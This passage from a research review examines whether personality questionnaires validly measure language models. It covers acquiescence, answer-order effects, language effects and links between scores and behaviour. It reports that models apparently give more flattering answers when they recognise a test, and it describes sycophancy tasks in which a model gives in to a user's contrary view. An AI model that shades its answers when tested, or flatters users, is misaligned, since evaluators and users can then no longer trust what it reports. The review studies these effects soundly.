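| Configural invariance | Which items belong to which factor | No scores yet |
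| Metric invariance | The loadings as well | How the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar invariance | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

The item about respect could fail at any step. Models' answers to it might correlate with their answers about obeying rules rather than those about compassion, which would place it in a different factor. It might belong to the right factor but have a loading of only 0.1, because developers train nearly every assistant to be courteous and the item barely distinguishes one from another. Or the loading might be the same as in people, but the intercept might be 4.6. A person and a model of equal agreeableness would then answer 3.8 and 4.6, and an evaluator who used the human equation would conclude that the model was 1.3 standard deviations more agreeable.

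Ranking GPT-5's conscientiousness against people's, or against GPT-4o's, requires all three steps to hold.

Researchers usually test this with confirmatory factor analysis. They specify which items belong to which factor, and software finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations in the data. One measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. Researchers often require at least .95. They then force the loadings, and next the intercepts as well, to be equal across groups, and check how much the fit worsens. A common rule is that the CFI should fall by no more than .01 at each step.

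*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compares answers that language models generated for simulated men and women. The comparative fit index (CFI) was .954 with the same factors in both groups, .953 when the loadings were also set equal, and .932 when the intercepts were set equal too. The items therefore related to their factors in much the same way in both groups, but a difference in average scores would be hard to interpret because the fit dropped with equal intercepts.

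### Looking for five factors

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tried to find the human factor structure in answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat 70B, all since superseded. (*Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* has nearly the same abstract and is apparently an earlier version of the paper, so the two should count as one study.)

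The researchers first looked for contradictory answers. They gave each model, without a persona, a 50-item Big Five test that about a million people had taken online. For every person and model, they flipped the answers to reverse-keyed items, so 5 became 1, and subtracted the average of those flipped answers from the average for the other items. A person who agrees that she is extraverted and disagrees that she is introverted gets a difference near zero. A respondent who answers 5 to everything gets 5 − 1 = 4.

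People averaged close to zero on this measure. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, which fewer than one in 200 people would reach. Both models often agreed with an item and also with its opposite. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

The team then gave the BFI-2 to each model playing 100 characters, because without characters most of the answers never varied, even at higher temperatures. The characters came from the same collection of dialogues that Serapio-García and colleagues used. None of the three models produced the five clean groups of items found in human data. GPT-4's answers partly separated the reverse-keyed items from the rest, as people's answers do, but the other two models' did not.

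The table shows the results from presenting each item in a separate conversation. The human figure for the five-factor fit comes from a different Big Five questionnaire.

| Respondents | Average alpha | CFI, one factor per trait, tested singly | CFI, all five factors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .70 | .51 | .24 |
| GPT-4 | .90 | .74 | .53 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .85 | .47 | .29 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .71 |

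The human data also fall well short of a CFI of .95, so a low CFI doesn't by itself show that a test has failed in models. A more telling difference is that splitting each trait into its three facets raised the human CFI from .79 to .90 but lowered GPT-4's from .74 to .50. Adding a factor for acquiescence gave the human data an acceptable or very nearly acceptable fit, but with that factor the software could not find a solution for any of the models.

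Sühr and colleagues therefore never compared loadings or intercepts, because that comparison makes sense only if the same factors exist in both groups. Their sample of a hundred characters is small for a factor analysis of 60 items, and some of the poor fit may be sampling error. The contradictory answers don't depend on any factor analysis, though.

### Why a high alpha proves little

GPT-4's alpha of .90 was higher than the human figure, although its answers lacked the human structure. This can happen because alpha depends only on how the items within a scale vary together, not on whether they vary just as closely with the items of every other scale.

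Suppose that models differ in only one respect, which is how thoroughly their developers have trained them to be good assistants. The better-trained ones describe themselves as kinder, more careful, calmer, more curious and more sociable. Every item in the questionnaire, once scored in the desirable direction, then correlates .5 with every other item. For a scale of nine items with equal variances,

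α = (9 × .5) / (1 + 8 × .5) = 4.5 / 5 = .90.

The total scores on two such scales, say agreeableness and conscientiousness, would have a correlation of .90. If each item has a variance of 1, the covariance of the totals is 9 × 9 × .5 = 40.5 and the variance of each total is 9 + 9 × 8 × .5 = 45, which gives 40.5 / 45 = .90. Two scales that are each .90 reliable can't correlate more strongly than that unless their errors are related, so these two measure the same thing.

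In the next table, the correlations within each scale stay at .5, and only the correlations between items on different scales change. The last column corrects for measurement error.

| Correlation between items on different scales | Alpha of each scale | Correlation between scales | Corrected for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | .90 | .90 | 1.00 |
| .3 | .90 | .54 | .60 |
| .1 | .90 | .18 | .20 |

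An evaluator who looked only at alpha would report reliable traits in all three cases.

A habit of agreeing or disagreeing can also inflate alpha. If all the items on a scale point the same way, respondents who agree with everything get high totals and those who disagree with everything get low totals, so the items correlate even if their content is unrelated. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested this by giving 56 instruction-tuned models 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha was between .85 and .96. On scales where half the items were reverse-keyed, the items were almost uncorrelated on average, and some alphas were negative. The correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average inter-item correlation was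 −.95 in models and −.41 in people.

### When each model counts as one respondent

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, ran the largest test of the Big Five across models. They first assessed content validity, or whether the items of five Big Five inventories were suitable for language models. The original items, written for people, did not reach a sufficient standard, but items adapted for language models could.

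The original items did badly because some, such as "I like to go to parties", presuppose a body and a social life. Some current models decline to answer such items. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), Shao, Tao and colleagues gave a 50-item Big Five test to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each item up to five times if they got no usable answer, but still had none for 25% of the extraversion items and 27% of the emotional stability items. These figures cover refusals, replies that the item doesn't apply to an AI, and replies in the wrong format.

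If an evaluator rewrites an item about parties to ask about long, chatty conversations, it may suit a model better, but the human averages for the old item no longer apply. She would have to give the new item to people as well before comparing their scores with the model's.

Zierahn and colleagues gave the best of the five inventories to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. If individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, the models' levels would have a standard deviation of only about 0.17 points (the square root of .03). The scores also lacked the five-trait structure found in people. Four of the traits correlated with one another at .92 or more, so they were almost a single trait, much as in the invented example of the good assistant. The team concluded that the scores do not measure anything equivalent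 to human personality.

They also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned versions had shifted towards socially desirable traits. This shift could partly explain why the traits merged into a single factor. Suppose half of a sample are base models that average 3.0 on every trait, and half are tuned models that average 4.0. Within each half, the traits are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 0.15. Across the whole sample, any two traits would correlate at about .92, purely because of the gap between the halves. The single factor would then reflect whether a model had been tuned, and tuned models might still differ from one another in several ways. But this wouldn't be evidence that they differ along the Big Five traits in particular.

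The small differences between models are compatible with the finding by Shao and colleagues that models have distinctive profiles, because small differences can be very repeatable. About 82% of the time, a program could tell which of the nine models had given a set of answers, compared with 11% by guessing. The program also used answers from seven questionnaires, including some on morality and dominance. It would succeed just as well if each model had its own odd way of using the answer scale, so recognising a model from its answers doesn't show that those answers measure traits.

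Meyer and colleagues measured how much of the difference between models comes from such habits. They treat a respondent's average answer on ordinary items as the respondent's trait level plus a bias, or tendency to answer high or low whatever the item. On a five-point scale, the average on reverse-keyed items, before the answers are flipped, is 6 minus the trait level, plus the same bias. Subtracting the reverse-keyed average from the ordinary one, halving the result and adding 3 gives the trait level. The mean of the two averages, minus 3, gives the bias.

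Suppose a model averages 4 both on items like "I worry about things" and on items like "I keep my cool". Its neuroticism is 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3, which is neutral, and its bias is (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1. An evaluator would call the model anxious if they used only the worry items and calm if they used only the composure items.

The two averages should move in opposite directions across respondents if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and rise and fall together if they differ mainly in bias. The correlations between the averages were −.69 to −.82 among 20,993 people who took the IPIP-NEO-300, and +.61 to +.81 among the 56 models. On these figures, bias accounts for 81–90% of the systematic variation between models on the five traits, compared with 9–16% between people.

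Most of the 56 models were open, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and five of them gave the same answer to every item. Excluding those five lowered the correlations only to between +.55 and +.74. The correlations were weaker but still positive for the ten proprietary models.

This is strong evidence against ranking models by their Big Five scores, but weaker evidence that the default profile most assistants share isn't real. If every leading assistant were equally agreeable, even a small bias would account for all the variation in their agreeableness scores. To learn whether the shared profile is real, an evaluator has to check that the assistants reject the reverse-keyed items as firmly as they accept the others, and then look at how they behave outside the questionnaire.

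Researchers also disagree about what causes the bias. Sühr and colleagues suggest that models learn to agree because the people who rate their replies during training prefer agreement. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause open, but object that some models lean towards disagreeing, which a general habit of pleasing the user would not produce.

### How the choice of respondents changes the answer

How closely the items on a personality scale correlate depends on whether the respondents are personas or models. When GPT-4o answered the IPIP-NEO-300 under the 1,250 persona prompts of Serapio-García and colleagues, its scales had alphas of .95 to .97. Across the 56 models, items on evenly keyed scales like these were on average nearly unrelated. Both results can be right because GPT-4o answered consistently for each character, so that one who worries a lot would also deny keeping his cool. The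 56 models answered without characters, and they mostly differed in ways other than the traits the scales are meant to measure.

A persona sample therefore tests what a model has learned about people. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen tested this knowledge separately in 14 Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They gave each model the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and had it predict the same people's answers on six others. The correlations between scales followed the same pattern in the predictions as in the real answers but were stronger, so the simulated people were more consistent than the real ones.

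The factor structure also depends on which characters the researchers choose. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, a 2025 attempt to recreate the HEXACO research with simulated people, found ten factors in one population and eight in another. Researchers who write characters by setting the levels of five traits independently should expect to find five factors, because they built those factors into the characters.

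In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared three OpenAI models with 365 people in Britain on a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and a 42-item test of dark traits such as sadism. They collected about 400 sets of answers from each model without personas, drawing the temperature at random between 0 and 1 to vary the answers.

The people's answers to the HEXACO items formed seven factors rather than six, but most of the items grouped sensibly. GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some items in all 401 runs, which made a factor analysis impossible. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever their subject. On the dark traits, the two models' answers shared too little variance to justify a factor analysis.

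Comparing only averages would have given a more alarming result, because GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and on rage over unmet entitlements. But its honesty and humility scores rose with its dark-trait scores, with correlations of about +.4, whereas in people these correlations ran from −.33 to −.57. It therefore makes little sense to call GPT-3.5 cruel based on its cruelty score.

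Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the human traits may not exist in language models at all. Their data can't establish this, because nobody can validate a test on a single individual, and a model may be more like an individual than a population. They partly recognise this problem, but reply that an individual's scores on honesty and cruelty should still move in opposite directions. However, a pattern found across people need not hold within one person. Faster typists may make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they are more skilled, yet any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Repeated runs of one model could likewise fail to show the pattern found across people.

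Each kind of sample can therefore support a different claim.

| Respondents | Result | Question the sample can answer |
|---|---|---|
| One model playing many characters (Serapio-García; Sühr) | High alphas, but no clean five factors in Sühr's data | Does the model portray people who differ as real people do? |
| One model run many times (Peereboom) | Mostly arbitrary factors | How steady are its answers? |
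| Many models, once each or more (Zierahn; Meyer) | Four traits merge; bias dominates | Do models differ from one another along the five traits? |

Researchers who want to simulate survey respondents need the kind of evidence in the top row, while companies choosing between assistants need the kind in the bottom row, where the results are worst for the Big Five. None of these samples yet justifies placing a model on the human scale, because no team got far enough to test whether the loadings and intercepts for models match those for people.

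### Would the MBTI do any better?

The objection to items about a human life applies equally to the MBTI. Shao and colleagues also gave their nine models the OEJTS, the free imitation of the MBTI. They got no usable answer to 17% of its items, almost the same share as on the Big Five test. The share was 36% on the OEJTS extraversion scale, the highest of any scale in the study.

The criticism that models agree with everything applies to 16Personalities but not to the official MBTI, which uses forced-choice items. But a model can tend to choose the option with a certain label or position. Meyer and colleagues found such biases in choices between lotteries, so an evaluator would need to swap the order of the options in half of the items.

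Forced choices may have reduced flattering answers in Wang and colleagues' comparison, and they might also weaken the single "good assistant" factor. The four MBTI scales could then be more distinct in models than the Big Five scales are. But once the desirable answer is no longer obvious, the MBTI scores could equally be just noise.

Four-letter types depend more than trait scores on equal intercepts. If training raised every model's answers on thinking–feeling by the same amount, the models would stay in the same order and an evaluator could still compare them with one another, but many would cross the midpoint and change letter. The letter has its intended meaning only if the midpoint separates models into the same two groups that the publisher believes it separates people into, and the evidence for two groups is poor even in people.

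No one seems to have published a factor analysis or a test of measurement invariance for the MBTI, or for an imitation of it, with language models as respondents. Shao and colleagues report neither for the OEJTS, and the nine models they tested would be too few for either. The factor analyses that support the MBTI's four scales all used people, so they transfer to models no better than those behind the BFI-2. A proper test would need a few hundred models to answer without personas, with the order of the options balanced, and a group of people to answer the same items for comparison.

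## How much do wording, answer format and language change a model's score?

Reversing the answer options or translating the questionnaire can move a model's Big Five score by half a point or more on a five-point scale. GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ by about that much on conscientiousness, so a change of set-up can easily be mistaken for a difference between models. Most of these errors are simple to fix. For one of them, a model's tendency to agree with every statement, the official MBTI has a better answer format than the Big Five Inventory.

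### Wording and the order of the options

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, compared three prompts that other research teams had already used. The first listed five lettered options, starting with "Very Accurate". The second numbered the options, with 1 for "Very much like me". The third listed no options and asked for a score from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). The team also reversed each prompt, so that the options ran the other way or 5 meant agreement. ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models then answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire under all six versions, at a temperature near zero. These are ChatGPT's average scores:

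| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.48 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 3.72 | 4.27 |
| Lettered, reversed | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 3.93 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.08 | 3.20 |
| Numbered, reversed | 3.68 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.35 | 3.75 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 |
| Score from 1 to 5, reversed | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 3.55 |

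ChatGPT's scores differed significantly in 29 of 30 comparisons between versions, and the Llama 2 models' scores did in 19 to 26 of 30. Reversing the options has no such effect on people, according to the studies that Gupta and colleagues cite.

Gupta and colleagues probably averaged the answers without flipping those to reverse-keyed items. If so, the table shows how readily ChatGPT agreed with statements of any kind, not how extraverted or anxious it described itself as being. Under one version, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items. At least seven of those items are reverse-keyed, so a model that gave the same answer throughout should have received some 4s and some 2s. ChatGPT's five scores also rise and fall together, neuroticism included, although other researchers found that GPT-3.5 scored well below people on neuroticism.

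The last two rows raise a second doubt, because their scores are nearly mirror images around the midpoint of 3. ChatGPT may have picked digits slightly above 3 whether a high number meant agreement or disagreement. Or the researchers may not have scored the two versions in the same direction, in which case ChatGPT's level of agreement hardly changed. The experiment shows that ChatGPT's answers depended on the prompt, but it probably exaggerates how far a properly scored profile would have moved. In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) are less pessimistic, citing a 2024 study by Jen-tse Huang's team and writing that models' results are generally consistent across similar prompts, with some anomalies.

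Some of the same researchers had earlier given about 1,000 Big Five items to several base models (Song, Gupta and colleagues, 2023, *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*). One model, GPT-NeoX-20B, chose "Very Accurate" for 98.9% of the items, yet its scores did not stand out from the human averages.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
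| GPT-NeoX-20B | 3.38 | 3.06 | 3.23 | 2.89 | 3.60 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, options reversed | 2.62 | 2.90 | 2.72 | 3.08 | 2.38 |
| People | 3.44 | 3.60 | 3.41 | 3.66 | 2.80 |

The scoring key explains these numbers. Let p be the share of a trait's items on which agreement raises the score. A model that always answers "Very Accurate" gets 5 on those items and 1 on the rest, so its average is

5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

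If GPT-NeoX-20B always picked the first option, its neuroticism score of 3.60 implies that p, the share of items on which agreement raises the score, is .65. The researchers then reversed the options, so that "Very Inaccurate" came first. A model that always picks the first option would now average p + 5(1 − p), or 2.40, and GPT-NeoX-20B scored 2.38. The same calculation predicts its other four reversed scores to within 0.05. GPT-NeoX-20B was choosing the first option whatever the item, so its neuroticism score depended only on the order of the options and the mix of items.

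### Agreeing with everything

Current assistants do read the items, but many still lean towards agreement or disagreement. How much this changes a score depends on the share of reverse-keyed items. Suppose that every answer lies d points above the midpoint of 3, and that a share q of a trait's items are reverse-keyed. Ordinary items then score 3 + d and reverse-keyed items score 3 − d, so the average is

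(1 − q)(3 + d) + q(3 − d) = 3 + d(1 − 2q).

The BFI-44 reverse-keys three of its eight extraversion items and two of its ten openness items. A model that answers 4 to everything (d = 1) therefore scores 3.25 on extraversion and 3.6 on openness. The next table gives this model's scores on all five traits for three questionnaires, with fractions showing how many items are reverse-keyed. The IPIP-NEO-120 scores use the key that Li and colleagues print.

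| Trait | BFI-44 | IPIP-NEO-120 | BFI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.60 (2 of 10) | 3.00 (12 of 24) | 3.00 (6 of 12) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.11 (4 of 9) | 2.92 (13 of 24) | 3.00 (6 of 12) |
| Extraversion | 3.25 (3 of 8) | 3.50 (6 of 24) | 3.00 (6 of 12) |
| Agreeableness | 3.11 (4 of 9) | 2.58 (17 of 24) | 3.00 (6 of 12) |
| Neuroticism | 3.25 (3 of 8) | 3.42 (7 of 24) | 3.00 (6 of 12) |

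An evaluator would report openness as this model's strongest trait with the BFI-44, but with the IPIP-NEO-120 would describe the model as sociable, rather anxious and disagreeable.

The same formula shows that acquiescence can't explain the default profile of most assistants. Even a model that answered 5 to every item of the BFI-44 would score 3.22 on conscientiousness, 4.2 on openness and 3.5 on neuroticism. GPT-4o scored 4.12, 4.68 and 1.98 on those traits, so it must have answered ordinary and reverse-keyed items differently.

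The balanced BFI-2 removes most but not all of the error. Suppose a model without any bias would answer 5 to every ordinary item and 1 to every reverse-keyed one, for a score of 5. A tendency to answer one point higher can't raise the 5s, but it turns the 1s into 2s, which are reverse-scored as 4s, so the score falls to 4.5. This matters in practice because assistants often score near the ends of the scale. A score of 3.0 also remains ambiguous unless the evaluator compares answers to the ordinary and reverse-keyed items, as Sühr and colleagues did.

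The official MBTI avoids acquiescence because each item makes respondents choose between two options, so they can't agree with both. But a model can still favour whichever option comes first. If a test listed the extraverted option first in 13 of its 21 extraversion–introversion items, a model that always chose the first option would score as an extravert by 13 to 8. Asking every item in both orders would split that model's answers evenly.

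Some studies use imitations of the MBTI that ask how strongly the model agrees with each statement, such as 16Personalities or Heston and Gillette's version of the OEJTS. These tests lack the protection that the MBTI's forced-choice format gives against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

### Answers that look good

Balanced keying does nothing about social desirability bias. A respondent who always gives the flattering answer agrees that she is a reliable worker and denies that she is ever irresponsible, and both answers raise her conscientiousness score.

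Salecha and colleagues (2024) reported social desirability bias in language models in *PNAS Nexus*. According to PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*, they found it in GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2. The models' scores shifted towards high extraversion and conscientiousness and low neuroticism, and the shift was larger in newer and bigger models. Cadei and Internò add that the bias grew when the researchers asked more questions in one batch. This increase is better evidence of bias than a flattering profile alone, because the answers became more flattering while the items stayed the same.

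PsyPost attributes the batch effect to the models, which seem to recognise a test and try to look better. But St John's College notes that earlier answers also influence later ones within a conversation, and this alone could explain the effect. Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at the first answer in each batch. If the model has read all the questions before it starts, recognising a test would make even the first answer more flattering, whereas earlier answers could influence only the later ones.

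The trend towards more flattering scores also appears across studies. Cadei and Internò combined the five trait scores of each of their 31 models into a desirability score from 0 to 1, which rose by 0.047 a year. Conscientiousness rose fastest, by 0.077 a year, or about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. They counted extraversion as undesirable. Counting it as desirable, as Salecha and colleagues did, lowers the yearly rise in the combined score only slightly, to 0.042.

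It is less clear that the trend measures a growing bias. The dataset starts with models from 2020, before developers routinely trained models as assistants, and Zierahn and colleagues found that this training moves scores in the desirable direction. Scores would also rise if newer models actually behaved more conscientiously. Psychologists can call a person's flattering answer biased when friends or records contradict it, and testing a model for the same bias means checking its answers against its behaviour.

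### Big Five items in forced-choice form

Forced choice can reduce social desirability bias as well as acquiescence, as long as the options sound equally good. Li and colleagues built a Big Five test on this principle. They had six models rate the social desirability of each of the 120 IPIP-NEO items from 1 to 10, then sorted the items into blocks of three. The items in each block came from three different traits and had desirability ratings no more than two points apart. A model taking the test ranked the three statements from most to least like itself. Ranking an item first added one point to its trait's score, and ranking it last subtracted one, with the signs reversed for reverse-keyed items.

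The team made five such tests from the same items in different combinations and presented every block in all six possible orders. For comparison, the same six models rated each item separately ten times on a seven-point Likert scale. Both experiments were in English and used a temperature of zero.

The Likert and forced-choice formats gave broadly similar profiles, with high conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism and extraversion. But on the Likert scale the models' conscientiousness and agreeableness scores were nearly identical, while in the forced-choice test most models scored clearly higher on conscientiousness. Extraversion also fell from low or moderate on the Likert scale to very low in the forced-choice test. Li and colleagues suggest that social desirability inflated the Likert extraversion scores, and that the lower scores suit systems that don't need to socialize.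 GPT-3.5 Turbo's profile differed from the other models' on the Likert scale but was much closer to theirs in the forced-choice test.

Li and colleagues conclude that forced choice distinguishes models better across the traits and gives more consistent results. They support this with a consistency index for each format.

| Model | Forced-choice index | Likert index | Average gap behind the Likert index |
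|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .82 | .33 | 4.7 points |
| GLM-4 9B | .78 | .85 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .86 | .78 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | .92 | .73 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .90 | .67 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .93 | .70 | 2.1 |

The two indices measure different things, so a higher number in the first column doesn't show that forced choice is more reliable. The Likert index is 1 minus one-seventh of the average gap between a trait's ordinary items and its reverse-keyed items, after flipping the reverse-keyed scores. The last column gives that gap, calculated from the index. Llama 3.1 8B's gap is 4.7 points, the same as a model would get by answering about 6.3 to every item or about 1.7 to every item. Smaller gaps may partly reflect differences in what the items ask about, because some facets have items keyed in only one direction. For example, all four modesty items are reverse-keyed, and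 a model can be trusting without being modest.

For each pair of statements in a block, the forced-choice index is the share of the six presentations, which varied the statements' order, in which the model ranked the two in its more usual order. A model that ranked statements only by position would score .50. One that ranked them at random would average about .66, because six random rankings seldom split exactly three to three. GLM-4 9B's .78 is therefore only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect consistency. DeepSeek-V3's .93 is almost four-fifths of the way, which is good evidence that the statements' content determined most of its rankings. But the model may still have been ranking statements by their desirability, which could differ by up to two points within a block.

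Forced choice also has a cost that Likert scales don't. Imagine two models that would rate three statements as follows on a seven-point scale.

| Statement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Works hard | 7 | 4 |
| Sympathises with others | 6 | 3 |
| Makes friends easily | 5 | 2 |

Both models rank the statements in the same order, so they get the same forced-choice scores, even though Model A describes itself as much higher in all three traits. The scores show the order of the traits in a model's self-description but not the level of each. The format also causes some of the wider separation between conscientiousness and agreeableness, because a model can't rank every statement first.

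The MBTI's items don't have this second problem. Each one asks for a choice between the two ends of a single scale, so choosing extraversion over introversion doesn't lower the score for thinking or judging. A Big Five test could copy that design for extraversion, where "talkative" and "quiet" are both acceptable answers. It would be much harder for agreeableness, because few people or models would choose "cold" over "kind".

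Li and colleagues also write that temperature affects forced-choice answers less than Likert answers, but they varied the temperature only for the forced-choice test. On that test, the trait scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 were stable at temperatures from 0 to 1, while those of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GLM-4 9B shifted noticeably above 0.7.

### The language of the questionnaire

A 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* gave the BFI-2 to five chatbots in English and Chinese, 30 times in each language. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian report on the study, lists them as ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat, which also took the test in French. Two of the openness results were:

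| Model | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.03 | −0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.38 | 4.81 | +0.43 |

ChatGPT-4o scored higher on openness than DeepSeek-V3 in English, but DeepSeek-V3 scored clearly higher in Chinese. If the Chinese items were just harder to agree with, both scores should have fallen, so something about the models must differ between the languages, perhaps the text they learned from or how their developers trained them to answer. PCWPlus reports that the chatbots were fairly consistent from run to run, so thirty repetitions in one language would not have revealed this difference. The chatbots' profiles also didn't match those of people in the countries where their developers are based.

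Scores can differ between studies even when the test is in the same language. Wang and colleagues also gave DeepSeek a Chinese BFI-2 and got an openness score of 4.29, about half a point below the 4.81 in the newer study. That difference is larger than the one between DeepSeek-V3's English and Chinese scores. The two teams may have tested different versions of the model or worded their instructions differently.

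Li and colleagues found smaller effects for GPT-4o with the forced-choice test. They compared four models in six languages, and GPT-4o's profile changed the least while GPT-3.5 Turbo's changed the most. The effects may be smaller because language affects how readily a model agrees more than which statements it prefers, and a ranking records only the preferences. But the questionnaires also differed, and Li and colleagues used volunteer translations without rigorous academic validation. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* gave GPT-4o the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire in six languages and also found significant but subtle differences with no clear pattern. Social desirability was high in all six languages.

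A prompt in Korean may also lead a model to answer as a Korean would. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) varied the language of the ten-item TIPI separately from the nationality of the person the model was asked to simulate, which makes it possible to test this. GPT-4 reproduced the differences between Americans and South Koreans on all five traits, though its ratings were too high on average and varied less than people's. A model that can portray national differences on request might also do so when only the language of the prompt suggests a nationality.

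### Controls worth using

Varying the prompt is the most important control, because repeating the same prompt can't replace it. Suppose an evaluator words her instructions in five ways and gets conscientiousness scores of 4.6, 4.1, 4.4, 3.7 and 4.2. Their mean is 4.2, with a standard error of about 0.15. If she had run only the first wording 100 times, with the run-to-run variation that Sakai and colleagues found for GPT-5, she would have reported 4.6 with a standard error of 0.02. The second result looks much more precise but is probably further from the truth. Sakai and colleagues found that neither temperature nor GPT-5's reasoning effort moved the average scores much, so an evaluator with limited time should vary the wording first.

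Each wording should also appear with the options in both orders. For 60 items, five wordings and two orders make only 600 short prompts. It also helps to check which answer a model tends to choose when the prompt contains no meaningful statement. Song and colleagues did this and used the results to correct the models' answers.

The BFI-2 is a better choice than the BFI-44 for dealing with acquiescence, and the evaluator should report the averages for ordinary and reverse-keyed items separately. If the two averages disagree after the reverse-keyed items are reverse-scored, the combined score is not worth interpreting. The evaluator should start a new conversation for each item, and can then give the whole questionnaire in one batch to check for social desirability. If the model's answers become more flattering in the batch, its scores depend on the setting.

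A useful second test is a forced-choice version whose options are matched for desirability and shown in every order. If a model scores higher on conscientiousness than on agreeableness in both formats, acquiescence is unlikely to explain the difference. Comparing two models' self-reported levels of a trait still requires the Likert scores.

Evaluators should test a model in the language its users will speak, using a validated translation, and should not rank one model's Chinese scores against another's English scores. If an assistant will be used in several languages, they should report a separate profile for each, since an average of ChatGPT-4o's two openness scores, for example, would not describe the model accurately in either language.

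## Do the scores predict what a model does?

So far, a model's Big Five scores have predicted almost nothing about its behaviour in other tasks. Its answers to questions about one specific behaviour predict that behaviour better, but mostly when it gives them in the same conversation as the task, where the questions can change what it does.

### How well traits predict behaviour in people

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that, in people, a broad trait rarely correlates above about .20 with one specific behaviour. By the formula used earlier for retests, a correlation of .20 gives someone above the median on the trait a 56% chance of being above the median on the behaviour, compared with 50% by guessing. A weak link between a language model's scores and its behaviour is therefore not a failure in itself.

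Broad traits do better at predicting many acts together. Suppose that 20 different acts each correlate at .20 with conscientiousness and at .10 with one another. A person's total over all 20 then correlates with her conscientiousness at

20 × .20 / √(20 + 20 × 19 × .10) = .53.

Marta's conscientiousness score doesn't help her employer much in predicting whether this week's expense report will be on time, but it may help quite a lot in predicting how reliable she is over a year. An evaluator may want to know whether a model gives in to users who are wrong. That is one kind of act, and broad traits predict a single kind of act poorly even in people.

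### Trait scores against behavioural tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. The models ranged from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model also did four tasks adapted from research on people:

- **Risk-taking:** The model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that most cards earned points and a few lost them.
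- **Implicit bias:** It matched good and bad words with two social groups.
- **Honesty:** It answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. One measure was whether its confidence matched its accuracy, and another was whether the two ratings agreed.
- **Sycophancy:** It answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion.

The team ran everything 27 times per model, varying the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and the temperature. They used human research to predict the direction of the link between each trait and behavior on each task. For example, agreeable people should give in to others more often.

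Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, though chance alone would make about 5% significant. Perhaps a change of system prompt or temperature affected both scores and behaviour. But 52% of the significant links ran in the predicted direction, about what chance would produce, so the traits' names did not indicate which way the behaviour would move.

The largest models did somewhat better. Counting all links, significant or not, the direction matched the human pattern 43–50% of the time for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above 50%, and with 12 models there is about a one in four chance that at least one would get such a result by luck. Still, the rise with size is a good reason to repeat the experiment on newer models.

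Some of the predictions are also questionable. Han and colleagues support the link between agreeableness and sycophancy by citing a study of how agreeableness relates to understanding other people's minds, which is different from deferring to them. If some of the expected directions are wrong for people too, a 52% success rate is weaker evidence that the scores fail to predict what a model does.

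### Questionnaire answers against ordinary responses

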